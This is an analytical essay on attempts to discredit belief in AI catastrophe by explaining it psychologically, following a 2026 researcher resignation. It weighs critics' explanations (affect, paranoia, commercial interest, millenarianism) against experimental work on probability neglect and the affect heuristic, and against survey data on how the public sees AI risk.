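# Psychological debunking of belief in AI catastrophe

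## What is the psychological explanation of belief in AI catastrophe, and who offers it?

Psychological debunking of belief in AI catastrophe is the attempt to discredit that belief by explaining why people hold it. An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or a disaster of comparable scale, caused by advanced AI. In this report, *concern* is the belief that such a catastrophe is likely enough to deserve serious action, and *dismissal* is the belief that it is too unlikely to deserve serious attention. A critic can argue against concern directly, for instance by giving reasons to think that machines will not become much more capable than people. Debunkers instead try to explain what leads people to be concerned. One of their explanations is that a frightening possibility produces a strong feeling, and the believer judges the risk by that feeling without ever asking how probable the disaster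 is.

Explanations of this kind came quickly in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, after three years of training models there and at its rival OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", and that this was not a marketing stunt. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes the thread at length. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (work on getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. In a follow-up he rated the risk from present models as low. He was worried about superintelligence,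 meaning AI smarter than the smartest humans, which he expected to come from AI systems that improve themselves. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*.

Some of those who replied disputed the forecast, but many criticized the forecasters. Within three days, the opinion site Issues & Insights ran an editorial titled *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026). The journalist Kat Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, blamed a campaign by billionaires to profit from people's panic. Nathan Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called Coxon's claim preposterous and set out to explain "why people get sucked into the AI extinction narrative in the first place".

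Two better-known writers quarrelled the same month. Steven Pinker, a psychologist, had been sceptical of AI catastrophe since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, is a co-author of "AI 2027", a scenario in which an AI exterminates humanity. On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. He complained that Pinker had said, or had helped others to say, that people fear AI because they are male, that their unconventional lives make them untrustworthy, and that they are paranoid. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, denied having called him paranoid, repeated that most of the "doomer" scenarios are preposterous, and asked him not to confuse an attack on an idea with an attack on a person. The request is fair, but a psychological explanation is hard to classify as one or the other, because it describes a person and critics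 often offer it as a reason to think less of the idea.

### The terms

*Affect* is a quick feeling that something is good or bad, such as the one a person has when milk smells slightly off, before thinking about bacteria. It can be much fainter than fear. The *affect heuristic* is the habit of judging how risky or beneficial something is by how one feels about it. Without looking up the accident figures, someone who loves motorcycles tends to rate riding as fairly safe and very useful, while a neighbour who hates the noise rates it as very dangerous and useless. *Probability neglect* is reacting to how bad an outcome is while hardly responding to how likely it is. An example is a parent who reads about a kidnapping and keeps the children indoors all summer, and would have done the same whether the odds were one in ten thousand or one in ten million.

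People who rely on the affect heuristic judge a risk by how they feel about it, which distorts their estimate. In probability neglect, a person may know the correct odds but ignore them when deciding how to act. Critics of concern about AI catastrophe shift between these two charges without distinguishing them, although each needs different evidence.

The remaining terms come from the theory of evidence. Suppose a mechanic tells a customer that her brakes are about to fail. The thickness of the brake pads is *first-order evidence* because it bears on the condition of the brakes themselves. If the garage pays him a commission on every brake job, that is *higher-order evidence*, which bears on how far to trust him. Learning about the commission *undercuts* his claim by removing the support his word gave it. The customer is then back where she was before he spoke, with no new reason to think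 her brakes are good. If a second mechanic measures the pads and finds them nearly new, his measurement *rebuts* the claim, because it gives her a reason to think the claim is false. A *debunking argument* concludes that a belief lacks support because of how it came about. In this example, it would rely on the commission.

### The causes that critics name

The most thoroughly psychological account is *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk at length. It starts with negativity bias, the tendency to attend to bad news more than to good, which the writer supposes evolution favoured because watchful ancestors survived. The post then compares fear of a treacherous AI to persecutory delusion, endless reading of AI news to obsessive-compulsive disorder, and the prophetic manner of some who give warnings to the grandiosity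 of mania. It calls the whole pattern projection, meaning that people transfer private and social anxieties to a new technology. The writer grants that some worries about AI are rational, including those about bias, lost jobs and military uses.

*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) is weak as a study of people who believe in AI catastrophe. It cites no measurement of anyone who worries about AI, and it bases its clinical comparisons on what the beliefs sound like. Pinker also says that many believers see AI as a malevolent force, which he traces to the human habit of reading motives into machines. That description does not fit the passage of "AI 2027" that he quotes to mock it, in which the AI kills people because they impede its factories and solar panels, not out of malice. Someone who believes in that scenario may be wrong, but the habit of seeing spite in machines does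 not explain the mistake.

A *New York Times* essay, relayed in Romanian by Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, groups alarm about AI with alarm about climate change and Covid. It finds in all three the hollow feeling in the stomach that comes from contemplating a sudden and overwhelming loss of control. The essay attributes that feeling partly to the crises themselves and partly to people's expectation of stable lives and solid institutions. This emotional explanation is modest because it allows that some of these panics will in time prove more justified than others.

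James A. Lewis offers a longer list of causes in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. He argues that nuclear war, a real existential threat, became the template for how people now imagine every other technology, and that films from *The Day the Earth Stood Still* to *Dr. Strangelove* carried this template into popular culture. He adds that the attacks of 2001, the financial panic of 2008 and the lost wars in the Middle East then weakened people's faith that democratic societies can manage change. Finally, he says that frightening stories draw larger audiences than happy ones, and that companies and commentators have learned to use this. Only the last cause rests on a general claim about feeling. The others belong to cultural history, though each might affect belief through people's mood.

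Several of these texts bring up fiction. Hamiel argues that someone who has watched many films about murderous robots comes away thinking such an event more likely, and with a false sense of understanding it. His explanation is closer to ease of imagination than to emotion, since a scene that comes readily to mind seems probable whether or not it is frightening. *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, a TechCentral.ie column, also blames science fiction, but for politicians' reaction to Coxon. It gives Coxon himself the benefit of the doubt, on the ground that having extreme worries is not a sign of being wrong.

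Others see a religious pattern. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described the AI-risk movement as a millenarian apocalypse cult, one that expects the present order to end soon and violently. The philosopher Eric Schliesser, in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science* (2026), observes that two groups of scientifically literate people now have an apocalyptic sensibility, one about the climate and one about AI, and that they have hardly any contact with each other. He finds secularised Christian ideas in both. He also points to the ancient Stoics, who thought the solar system was unstable and expected worlds to end repeatedly, based on their planetary science. If people with no Christian prophecy to secularise could forecast catastrophe, then a forecast's resemblance to religion does not identify its cause.

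Ben Landau-Taylor takes up the comparison with millenarianism in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026, months before the Coxon affair. He opens by joking that the demand for technological apocalypses seems to be much greater than the supply. Nuclear winter, overpopulation and resource depletion were each supposed to end civilisation, but none has. He finds that millenarian belief affected believers in ways remarkably similar to modern belief in techno-apocalypse, but he sets the parallel aside because millenarians expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia. He dates the first popular techno-apocalypse to the years just after the First World War.

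Landau-Taylor's history only partly supports a psychological explanation. In the nineteenth century, British and other intellectuals discussed the "coal question", the idea that coal would run out and industrial civilisation would end with it. They did so without the palpable anxiety of later writers on peak oil, and the public took almost no notice, so a forecast of collapse can circulate among educated people without much feeling behind it. After 1918 such anxiety was widespread, and Landau-Taylor attributes much of it to the shock of a war that seemed senseless. But he also says that the same people correctly inferred from the new weapons that still more destructive ones would follow, and went wrong when they extrapolated to the end of civilisation. He says outright that each prediction of doom has its own reasoning, which readers should evaluate apart from the general trend.

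A list of failed predictions is often mistaken for a psychological explanation. Issues & Insights cites Paul Ehrlich's 1970 forecast of mass starvation and President Carter's 1977 warning that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade. Its editorial writers say they would be concerned about AI if they had not heard so many such warnings. This argument relies on the forecasters' track record and needs no theory of their psychology, so it would have some force even if they had all been perfectly calm. But the record can never include a correct forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it, whereas people would have survived famine and exhausted oilfields to write about them.

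Status gets less attention as an explanation. *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns* calls AI doom a status marker among intellectuals who want to stand apart from ordinary optimism about technology. Hamiel points to audience capture, in which a writer produces more and more of what wins attention. In *The problem with P(doom)* (short for the probability of doom), the economist Tim Harford (2026) notes that forecasts can build a reputation even when they fail. His example is Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who advertised his successes heavily, though his Newtonian method did not work especially well.

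The explanation with the most advocates is commercial interest. Hamiel calls warnings of extinction a "human extinction humble brag", because they imply that the technology is powerful, and powerful technology attracts investors. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI approach their public listings, according to International Business Times. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has set the terms of the debate by drawing on a long history of stories about intelligent machines.

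In its simple form, the commercial explanation competes with the explanation from affect. It explains why a company would *say* that its product might kill everyone, and it works best if the company does not believe it. It fits Coxon poorly, since he resigned and accused his employer of gambling with people's lives. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, raises the question of sincerity in an interview for The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), and allows that marketing may be part of the story for some. Ball extends the commercial explanation to sincere belief by suggesting that technology companies have cultivated the myth of super-smart men with world-shaking inventions so successfully that they now seem to believe it themselves. On that reading, the belief comes from flattery, which is loosely a feeling but a different one from fear.

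Emotion is therefore the main explanation in the LessWrong post and the *New York Times* essay, and part of the explanation in Lewis's. It also plays a part in the commercial explanation, since Tenbarge's campaign could profit from panic only if people panicked, but there it explains only the audience's reaction. Most of these writers switch without saying so between the reader who shares a frightening post and the researcher who wrote it, though the researcher may have had other reasons for believing it.

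### The argument in standard form

None of these critics lays the argument out in steps. With affect as the cause, it runs like this:

1. Affect causes concern.
2. Affect would cause concern whether or not the danger were real.
3. Therefore concern is (a) false, or (b) less well supported than it seemed, or (c) held without justification.

The first premise is a claim about particular people, and a general human weakness does not establish it. It also assumes that the feeling causes the belief. *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Émile Torres, 2026) describes an "existential mood", a public mood that *arises from* the answers people assume to questions such as whether extinction is possible and how soon it could come. If that is right, the dread follows from the belief, and finding the two together in one person does not show which produced the other. The second premise makes the strong claim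 that the feeling is insensitive to the facts. In Landau-Taylor's history, popular alarm about weapons followed machine guns that had killed men by the hundred, so that feeling was at least partly a response to something real.

Whether the argument succeeds then depends on which of the three conclusions a critic draws. Conclusion (a) is a rebuttal, but it does not follow from the premises, which are not about machines or anyone's ability to control them. A critic who infers directly from the cause of the belief that it is false commits the genetic fallacy.

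It is unclear whether anyone uses the psychological explanation as evidence that the belief is false. In the CSIS essay, Lewis starts by calling the claims nonsense, then writes that the question is not whether the believers are right, "since they are not", but why they make such charges. He supports this verdict, if at all, with a list of earlier panics, not with the psychological explanation. Hamiel also argues against the belief before explaining it. He says Coxon's confidence depends on a superintelligence that does not exist and on a rapid process of self-improvement for which Hamiel sees no evidence. He also complains that believers never give specifics, a charge that does not obviously apply to "AI 2027", which describes the release of a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030. These arguments, good or bad, address whether the belief is true, while the psychology addresses why intelligent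 people hold it, granted that it is false. Used this way, the explanation adds nothing to the case against the belief, but it removes a puzzle that might otherwise have made a reader hesitate to reject it.

Pinker mixes psychological explanation with claims about the danger itself. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon’s hit piece on Enlightenment Now*, Pinker (2019) called the AI threat "completely hypothetical" and said that most AI researchers dismissed it. A few lines later he referred to "AI-fear-sowers", a label that implies a psychological explanation of the belief. He is more careful in an essay on the dangers of worrying about the apocalypse. There he discusses "collapse anxiety", the fear that civilisation may implode and nobody can do anything about it, but concedes that "people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real". He objects to the forecasts because nobody can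 replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes, which he argues makes risk assessments of very improbable events in complex systems unreliable.

Conclusion (b) is an undercutting claim, and it applies naturally to beliefs based on testimony. Suppose a reader gives AI catastrophe a 2% chance, hears that Hubinger puts it above 10%, and moves to 6% out of respect for his position. If the reader then learns that affect would have produced Hubinger's alarm in any case, the extra four points lose their support, and the reader should go back to 2%, but not to zero. Ball comes close to this argument when he objects that the press asked so little about where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and assumed that the people who make a technology must know best. His objection is to their testimony, so it doesn't weaken the view of a reader who never relied on it.

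Conclusion (c) concerns the believer. A juror who votes to convict because she dislikes the defendant's face holds her belief without justification, even if his fingerprints are on the safe, because she isn't relying on that evidence. In the same way, a commentator's concern might come entirely from affect even though there is a sound argument for concern that he has never read. Zach Freitas-Groff (2018) replied to Pinker along roughly these lines in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, arguing that there is a careful and tempered case for working on AI safety that does not rely on whatever biases some people have. If he is right about that case, (c) can be true of many believers and still give no reason to reject what they believe.

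### Probability, priority and alarm

People who say that concern about AI catastrophe is "just fear" may be dismissing a stated probability of catastrophe, such as Hubinger's. They may instead be dismissing the view that governments or donors should devote money and attention to this danger before others, or the feeling of alarm itself.

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe vary widely. Pinker reports that Alexander has put the chance that AI extinguishes humanity at between one in five and one in three. The Irish Times cites a group of nine forecasters who gave 30.5% for an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200. It also cites a group of 89 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and other experts, who gave 0.38% for extinction from AI by the end of this century. Véliz concludes that we can learn little about the world from such numbers.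 Some of the confusion comes from carelessness about what a number refers to. The same article gives 2030 as the deadline for Hubinger's 10% estimate, apparently through a mix-up with Coxon's "end of the decade", although Hubinger wrote "within the next decade". Unless an estimate specifies the event and the deadline, nobody can judge whether it is right or whether feeling has inflated it.

Where the claim is clear, the affect heuristic is the relevant charge, because it could raise someone's probability estimate. Probability neglect fits badly, since Hubinger has at least considered probability when he writes "more than 10%". Hamiel blurs this distinction when he says that doomers latch on to minuscule probabilities and blow them out of proportion. Hubinger's figure is not minuscule. To show that it should be, Hamiel needs evidence about AI itself, which would make the psychological explanation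 unnecessary.

How much priority people give to AI risk depends on more than how probable they think catastrophe is. Harford complains that attention to AI crowds out nuclear war, pandemics and financial collapse, a complaint he could make whatever the true odds. In the CSIS essay, Lewis worries that exaggerated fear will produce regulation that stifles economies and harms the less well-off most. Conversely, a person can reject every alarming estimate and still rank the danger high, because with about eight billion people alive, even a 0.38% chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of about 30 million lives. Someone who reasons this way may demand the same policy as someone who ignores the probability altogether. One could tell them apart by asking what they would think if the chance were a hundred times smaller. The expected loss would drop to about 300,000 lives, so the person who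 calculated it should become much less insistent, while the person who ignores the probability would not change their view.

Alarm is neither true nor false, so conclusion (a) cannot apply to it, but it can be out of proportion or bad for the person who feels it. Much of the practical advice in this literature addresses alarm. *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns* recommends confining worry about AI to a fixed period of 15 to 30 minutes a day. Freitas-Groff notes that Pinker's case against doom-laden forecasts includes their cumulative psychological effects. A person can accept all of this advice and keep the same estimate of the danger. One commenter on the LessWrong post said he already does something like this, in that he considers, plans and keeps an eye on things while trying not to worry.

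## What do the experiments on affect and probability neglect show?

Critics who say that fear makes people ignore probability are drawing, usually without naming it, on a small body of laboratory work about electric shocks, cancer and nuclear power. None of these experiments asked about AI. The evidence for probability neglect comes from experiments in which researchers told people the probability of a danger and asked how much they would pay to escape it. The evidence for the affect heuristic comes from people's ratings of how risky and how beneficial various technologies seemed.

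### Paying to avoid a shock or a cancer

The best-known result comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked some people to imagine an experiment with a chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and others to imagine one with a chance of losing $20. Within each group, some were told the chance was 1% and others 99%, and all said how much they would pay to avoid the outcome. The median payment to avoid losing the money was $1 at 1% and $18 at 99%, while for the shock it rose only from $7 to $10. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein relied heavily on these figures when he gave probability neglect its name in *Probability Neglect* (2002).

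Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles, held that people overweight small probabilities and respond weakly to changes in the middle of the range. Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed that this pattern is more extreme when the outcome stirs feeling. On their view, people still respond to probability, but they care a great deal about the steps from no chance of a shock to a slight chance and from near certainty to certainty, and not much about anything in between. A footnote in Zeckhauser and Sunstein's *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2009) gives another median from the same study, $19.86, apparently for escaping a certain shock. If so, the last percentage point added almost as much to the payment as the first 99 had. In proportion to that figure, avoiding a 1% chance of a shock would be worth about 20 cents, but the median participant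 offered $7.

Sunstein ran his own test on 83 law students at the University of Chicago. He asked them the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, and randomly gave each student one of four versions of the question. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000, and the cancer was either mentioned without detail or described as "very gruesome and intensely painful", eating away at the internal organs. Students ticked one of seven amounts, from $0 to "$800 or more". Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser later put the same question to 67 students at Harvard Law School.

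| Students | Cancer risk | Plain description: mean (median) | Vivid description: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 ($25) | $133 ($100) |
| Chicago | 1 in 100,000 | $194 ($100) | $241 ($100) |
| Harvard | 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 ($25) | $212 ($200) |
| Harvard | 1 in 100,000 | $241 ($100) | $250 ($100) |

The Chicago results are weaker than their reputation suggests. When the risk rose tenfold, the mean payment rose by 173% among students who read the plain description and by 81% among those who read the vivid one, so the second group still paid much more to remove the larger risk. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it. Sunstein acknowledges this, but calls the result "highly suggestive" because it agrees with other findings.

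The Harvard result was cleaner. Students given the plain description paid about four times as much to remove the larger risk, while those given the vivid one paid about the same for both. The abstract of the published version, Sunstein and Zeckhauser's *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2011), reports that payment "did not vary" despite a tenfold variation in risk. That is too strong, because only 28 students read the vivid description, and a comparison between groups of 13 and 15 can miss quite a large difference. Still, the pattern is what a critic of excessive precaution would look for. The gruesome wording more than tripled the payment to remove the one-in-a-million risk, to $212, and hardly changed the payment to remove the larger one. That works out to $212 million for each cancer avoided, compared with $25 million at the higher risk.

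In a later class the same students named the price at which they would accept a painful but not dangerous shock. If a student's price was below the experimenters' offer, the shock would go ahead at the experimenters' price, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. Some students faced a shock that was certain and others a 1% chance of one. When the shock was due straight after class, the median price was $50 in both groups. When it was due a year later, the medians were $100 for the certain shock and $50 for the 1% chance. The mean prices were about twice as high for the certain shock, but a few enormous answers inflated all the means, and the differences were far from statistically significant. The groups were again small, with 12 to 23 students each. But if students had responded at all proportionately to the hundredfold difference in probability, the effect should have shown up even in groups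 of that size.

It is less clear that emotion was responsible. This experiment had no unemotional comparison, such as a fine, so it cannot show that the students would have paid more attention to probability if the outcome had been less emotional. Zeckhauser and Sunstein expected a year of waiting to add anxiety and push prices up, but prices did not rise significantly. They suggest that the thought of a shock may be enough to produce the emotional state.

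Sunstein emphasises that people also respond weakly to small probabilities when no strong emotion is involved. He cites a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in which people would pay about the same for insurance whether the risk was one in 100,000, one in a million or one in ten million. Each participant saw only one of those figures, and few people know what to make of one in a million when they have nothing to compare it with. Nobody in the arsenic and shock experiments priced two probabilities side by side either. Comparison does not solve the problem, however, since people in another study Sunstein cites would pay only 20% more for a reduction in risk three times as large. Someone who reacts the same way to a one-in-a-million danger and a one-in-100,000 danger may therefore do so out of fear or just because they have difficulty with small numbers.

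### Attempts to repeat the finding

Rottenstreich and Hsee also asked people to choose between cash and a kiss from their favourite movie star. Most people preferred the cash when the prize was certain, but most preferred the kiss when they had only a slight chance of winning. This is what one would expect if people give too much weight to a small chance of something exciting.

Many Labs 2 repeated this experiment on a far larger scale. Laboratories in 36 countries retested 28 published findings on 15,305 people in all, and Klein (2018) counts 14 of the 28 as successful replications. The kiss result was not one of them. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives the effect as −0.08 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.13 to −0.03), which is tiny and in the opposite direction to the prediction. The project could detect effects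 of this general type, since another of Hsee's findings, that a $45 scarf seems a more generous gift than a $55 coat, came out slightly stronger in Klein's report than in the original.

The prediction that failed was about attractive prizes. Many Labs 2 did not rerun the shock experiment, and FORRT lists no other replication of the paper, so the contrast between $7 and $10 still depends on the original participants. The broader claim, that people attend less to probability when an outcome is nasty, has some independent support. In *Money does not stink*, people gambled with real losses of money and with real unpleasant smells. The researchers had matched each smell to the sum that participants would pay to avoid it, and participants were less sensitive to probability when the stake was a smell. The broader claim therefore seems more likely than not to be true, though disgust at a smell differs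 from dread of a catastrophe.

### Judging a technology by how it feels

People tend to think that risky things have little benefit and that beneficial things carry little risk. In practice, the dangerous technologies in use tend to be beneficial, since people rarely keep one that isn't. Finucane and colleagues (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, proposed that people base both judgments on how much they like or dislike the thing.

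In their first study, they made people judge under time pressure, and judgments of risk and benefit became more strongly opposed. That fits the proposal, because people in a hurry have less opportunity to weigh risks and benefits separately and should rely more on an overall impression. But the result would also fit if people in a hurry just take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", as they may do.

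The second study tested for a causal link between perceived risk and perceived benefit. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, then read a text about only one of the two attributes and rated both again. If a text about risk changes what people think of the benefits, the change must come from something other than the information in the text. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) is a preregistered replication of this study with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table gives the average change in ratings of the attribute that the text did not mention, on a ten-point scale.

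| What participants read | What the affect heuristic predicts | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit seems lower | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit seems higher | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk seems lower | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk seems higher | −0.14 |

The replication confirmed most of what Finucane and colleagues predicted, and this result is much firmer than anything on probability neglect. The one failure is a problem for anyone who wants to debunk concern, because their argument requires feeling to *raise* judged risk. Only the last two rows measure a change in judged risk. In those rows, good news about a technology's benefits made it seem safer, but bad news about its benefits did not make it seem more dangerous.

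There are reasons to be cautious about that result. The low-benefit texts persuaded people that the benefits were low, but they may not have upset anyone. The text on natural gas, for example, explained that gas cannot replace electricity for lighting or refrigeration. More disturbing material has produced the expected effect elsewhere. Efendic and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Keller and others in which photographs of houses in flooded regions raised people's sense of the risk. But such photographs also make floods easier to call to mind, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of feeling.

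The same difficulty affects the whole line of research. Neither the original study nor the replication showed that affect connected the ratings of risk and benefit, and Efendic and colleagues say that a more cognitive explanation remains possible. They cite later work in which getting people to recall instances of a danger changed their risk judgments more than changing their feelings did. If that holds up, Hamiel's suggestion that films about murderous robots make the event easy to imagine has better support than the suggestion that people are simply frightened. In the American sample, the inverse relationship between risk and benefit was also stronger among people in a pleasant mood, which does not fit the picture of panicky reasoners. Few participants were in a bad mood, so the study cannot show how they compare.

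Familiarity also appears to matter. In work from 2000 on how people judge financial assets, Yoav Ganzach found that they rated unfamiliar stocks by a general attitude. They expected high returns and low risk from stocks they thought were good, and the reverse from stocks they thought were bad. With familiar stocks, they associated higher returns with higher risk, as in standard finance theory. Superintelligence is extremely unfamiliar, so Ganzach's result gives some reason to expect people to judge it by general attitude too, but no reason to expect that attitude to be hostile. A favorable attitude could lead them to underestimate the risk, as it does when investors judge an unfamiliar company.

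### Neglecting a probability and overestimating it

In all the payment experiments, the researcher told participants the probability. A Harvard student who offered $200 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of a gruesome cancer had been given that figure and, so far as anyone knows, accepted it. These experiments can therefore explain why people take excessive precautions against a danger they know is improbable, but not why anyone believes a danger is probable.

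Sunstein himself separates his claim that vivid images make probability matter less to people from the claim that they can make an event seem more probable. He thinks both happen, and admits that in practice it will often be hard to tell which is driving someone's behaviour. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) extends the findings from shocks and arsenic to terrorist attacks, plane crashes and economic meltdown. Extending them to AI catastrophe is harder, because nobody can supply the correct probability as the experimenters did. The findings apply most directly to a person who has borrowed a number from someone else, such as the superforecasters' 0.38%, and then behaves as though the number made no difference.

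The affect heuristic does concern what people judge the risk to be, so it is more relevant to disputes about estimates. But participants rated how risky they considered nuclear power on a scale from one to ten, and a person can move from a five to a six because the worst accident now seems worse, without thinking it any likelier. *Affect Risk and Decision Making*, a review of the research, suggests that affect may also serve as a cue for judging probability. This is plausible, but neither the study by Finucane and colleagues nor its replication measured judgments of probability. In a study by Peter Sandman and colleagues, which Sunstein also describes, people reported a much greater threat from nuclear waste than from radon when the stated risk was identical, and the outrage that nuclear waste provokes had about as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. This result is also ambiguous,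 because some participants may have taken "threat" to mean how likely the harm was and others how bad it would be.

Suppose Anna gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance, Ben gives it 30%, and both want governments to halt the training of more powerful models.

Probability neglect does not explain either Anna's estimate of 1% or Ben's of 30%. It might explain why she wants the same policy as Ben although she thinks the danger thirty times less likely. She may be reacting to extinction as Rottenstreich and Hsee's participants reacted to the shock, when they offered $7 to avoid a 1% chance of it and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. But her agreement with Ben is poor evidence of this, because a halt is all-or-nothing, and someone who has weighed the expected loss of life can think it worthwhile at 1% as well as at 30%. The arsenic experiment was informative because students could tick a smaller sum for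 a smaller risk. A similar test would be to ask Anna what share of her income she would give up to remove the danger, and to ask a comparable group the same question with the chance set at 30%.

Ben's case is different because he puts the probability at 30%, so neglecting it would tend to make him do too little. Zeckhauser and Sunstein note that people who neglect probability will respond insufficiently when the probability is high. If Ben would give up no more than Anna to prevent something he thinks is thirty times as likely as she does, he might be the one neglecting probability. A critic who accuses him of probability neglect therefore implies that he should do more, given what he believes, which is presumably not what the critic meant.

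Their feelings may also depend less on probability than their decisions do. In an experiment on risky investments that Sunstein reports, the stated probabilities of loss and gain affected how much people would pay but had little effect on how worried they said they were. Anna could lie awake as often as Ben and still support much more modest measures. Her sleeplessness wouldn't show that she had ignored the 1% when deciding what to support.

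The affect heuristic could explain part of either estimate. If Ben dislikes AI, that may have raised his estimate to 30%. If Anna finds AI useful and enjoys working with it, that may have lowered hers to 1%, and the replication gives more support to this second effect. It found average shifts of about one point or less on a ten-point scale, but nobody has worked out how large a change in probability that would mean for someone choosing between 1% and 30%.

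What Sunstein calls alarmist bias might also have led Ben to a high figure. W. Kip Viscusi gave people two conflicting accounts of a risk, one from government and one from industry. They treated the more alarming account as more informative, whichever source it came from. Someone who reads one forecaster's low estimate of AI catastrophe and another's high one may likewise end up closer to the high one than the forecasters' records justify. Sunstein thinks this happens partly because any discussion of a danger draws attention to the worst case. Viscusi's finding concerns what people come to believe about a risk, so it bears on Ben's 30% in a way that the shock and arsenic experiments do not.

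## Is concern about AI catastrophe in fact produced by feeling?

The debunking argument starts from the premise that feeling causes concern about AI catastrophe. Two kinds of experiment could support this premise. In one, researchers change how people feel while giving everyone the same information about AI, and ask how likely a catastrophe is. If frightened people give higher estimates than calm ones, feeling has produced the difference. In the other, researchers apply the test from the shock and arsenic experiments to AI by varying the stated probability of catastrophe and seeing whether people would sacrifice more to prevent a more likely one.

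Most research on attitudes to AI measures how people feel about AI and how risky they think it is, and finds that people with worse feelings see more risk. The affect heuristic predicts that pattern, but it would also appear if feeling had no influence on belief, because believing in a danger makes people afraid. A homeowner who learns from a surveyor that her roof beams are rotten will sleep badly. A poll of her street would probably find the most anxiety among residents who expect their roofs to fall in, but that wouldn't show that anxiety caused the expectation.

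Researchers who study why people adopt AI at work or in class often assume that beliefs influence feelings. *Factors influencing intention to use AI in business decision making*, on employees in Malaysia's financial industry, proposes that perceived risk triggers worry and distrust, which then make people's attitude to the technology less favorable. *Mindfulness and AI adoption*, on Chinese media students, also describes fear as rising when users perceive risks in AI. Neither paper is about extinction, and proposing that belief influences feeling is not evidence that it does. It is also possible that belief and feeling have a common cause. A grim, well-argued lecture, for example, may give someone both new reasons to believe in catastrophe and a new sense of dread.

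### The public

Much of the public is not especially worried about AI. PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* describes a survey in which most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI is very bad". The researchers also measured personality and loneliness and asked about mental-health diagnoses, which a debunker might hope to connect with belief in doom. But "I worry that AI is very bad" mixes belief with feeling, so a person who thinks AI is very bad but doesn't worry about it has no good way to answer.

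Surveys by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that Americans most often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 1%, while the median answer was around 15%. Yet AI worried people less than nuclear weapons or climate change did. If dread had produced the higher estimates, people who gave a 15% chance of extinction would probably be very worried. Many of them may not have thought hard about what 15% means, which would be a different reason to distrust the number from the one debunkers give.

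*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found the strongest link between feeling and perceived risk. People rated 71 statements about AI, and the worse they felt about a statement, the more risk they saw in it. The correlation was −0.80, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. Feeling and perceived benefit correlated at +0.90, and perceived risk and perceived benefit at −0.52.

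Those three numbers allow a rough check on the direction of influence. If feeling drove both judgments and nothing else connected them, the correlation between risk and benefit should be about the product of the other two, or −0.72. The actual correlation is clearly weaker, which fits more easily with people judging risk and benefit somewhat separately and combining them into an overall feeling. The check isn't decisive, because the more powerful uses of AI may really be both riskier and more useful than the trivial ones, which would also weaken the negative correlation.

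*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) treats people's overall valuation of AI as a trade-off between risk and benefit, and finds that the public weighs risk half as heavily as benefit. Gabbiadini et al. (2024) likewise found that perceived social risk and perceived social value work in opposite directions, in a preliminary study that was also correlational. None of this evidence is specifically about catastrophe. In the survey of 71 statements, people saw the most risk in criminals misusing AI, AI supervising private life and AI determining warfare. Someone's feelings about surveillance may be little evidence of why they do or don't expect extinction.

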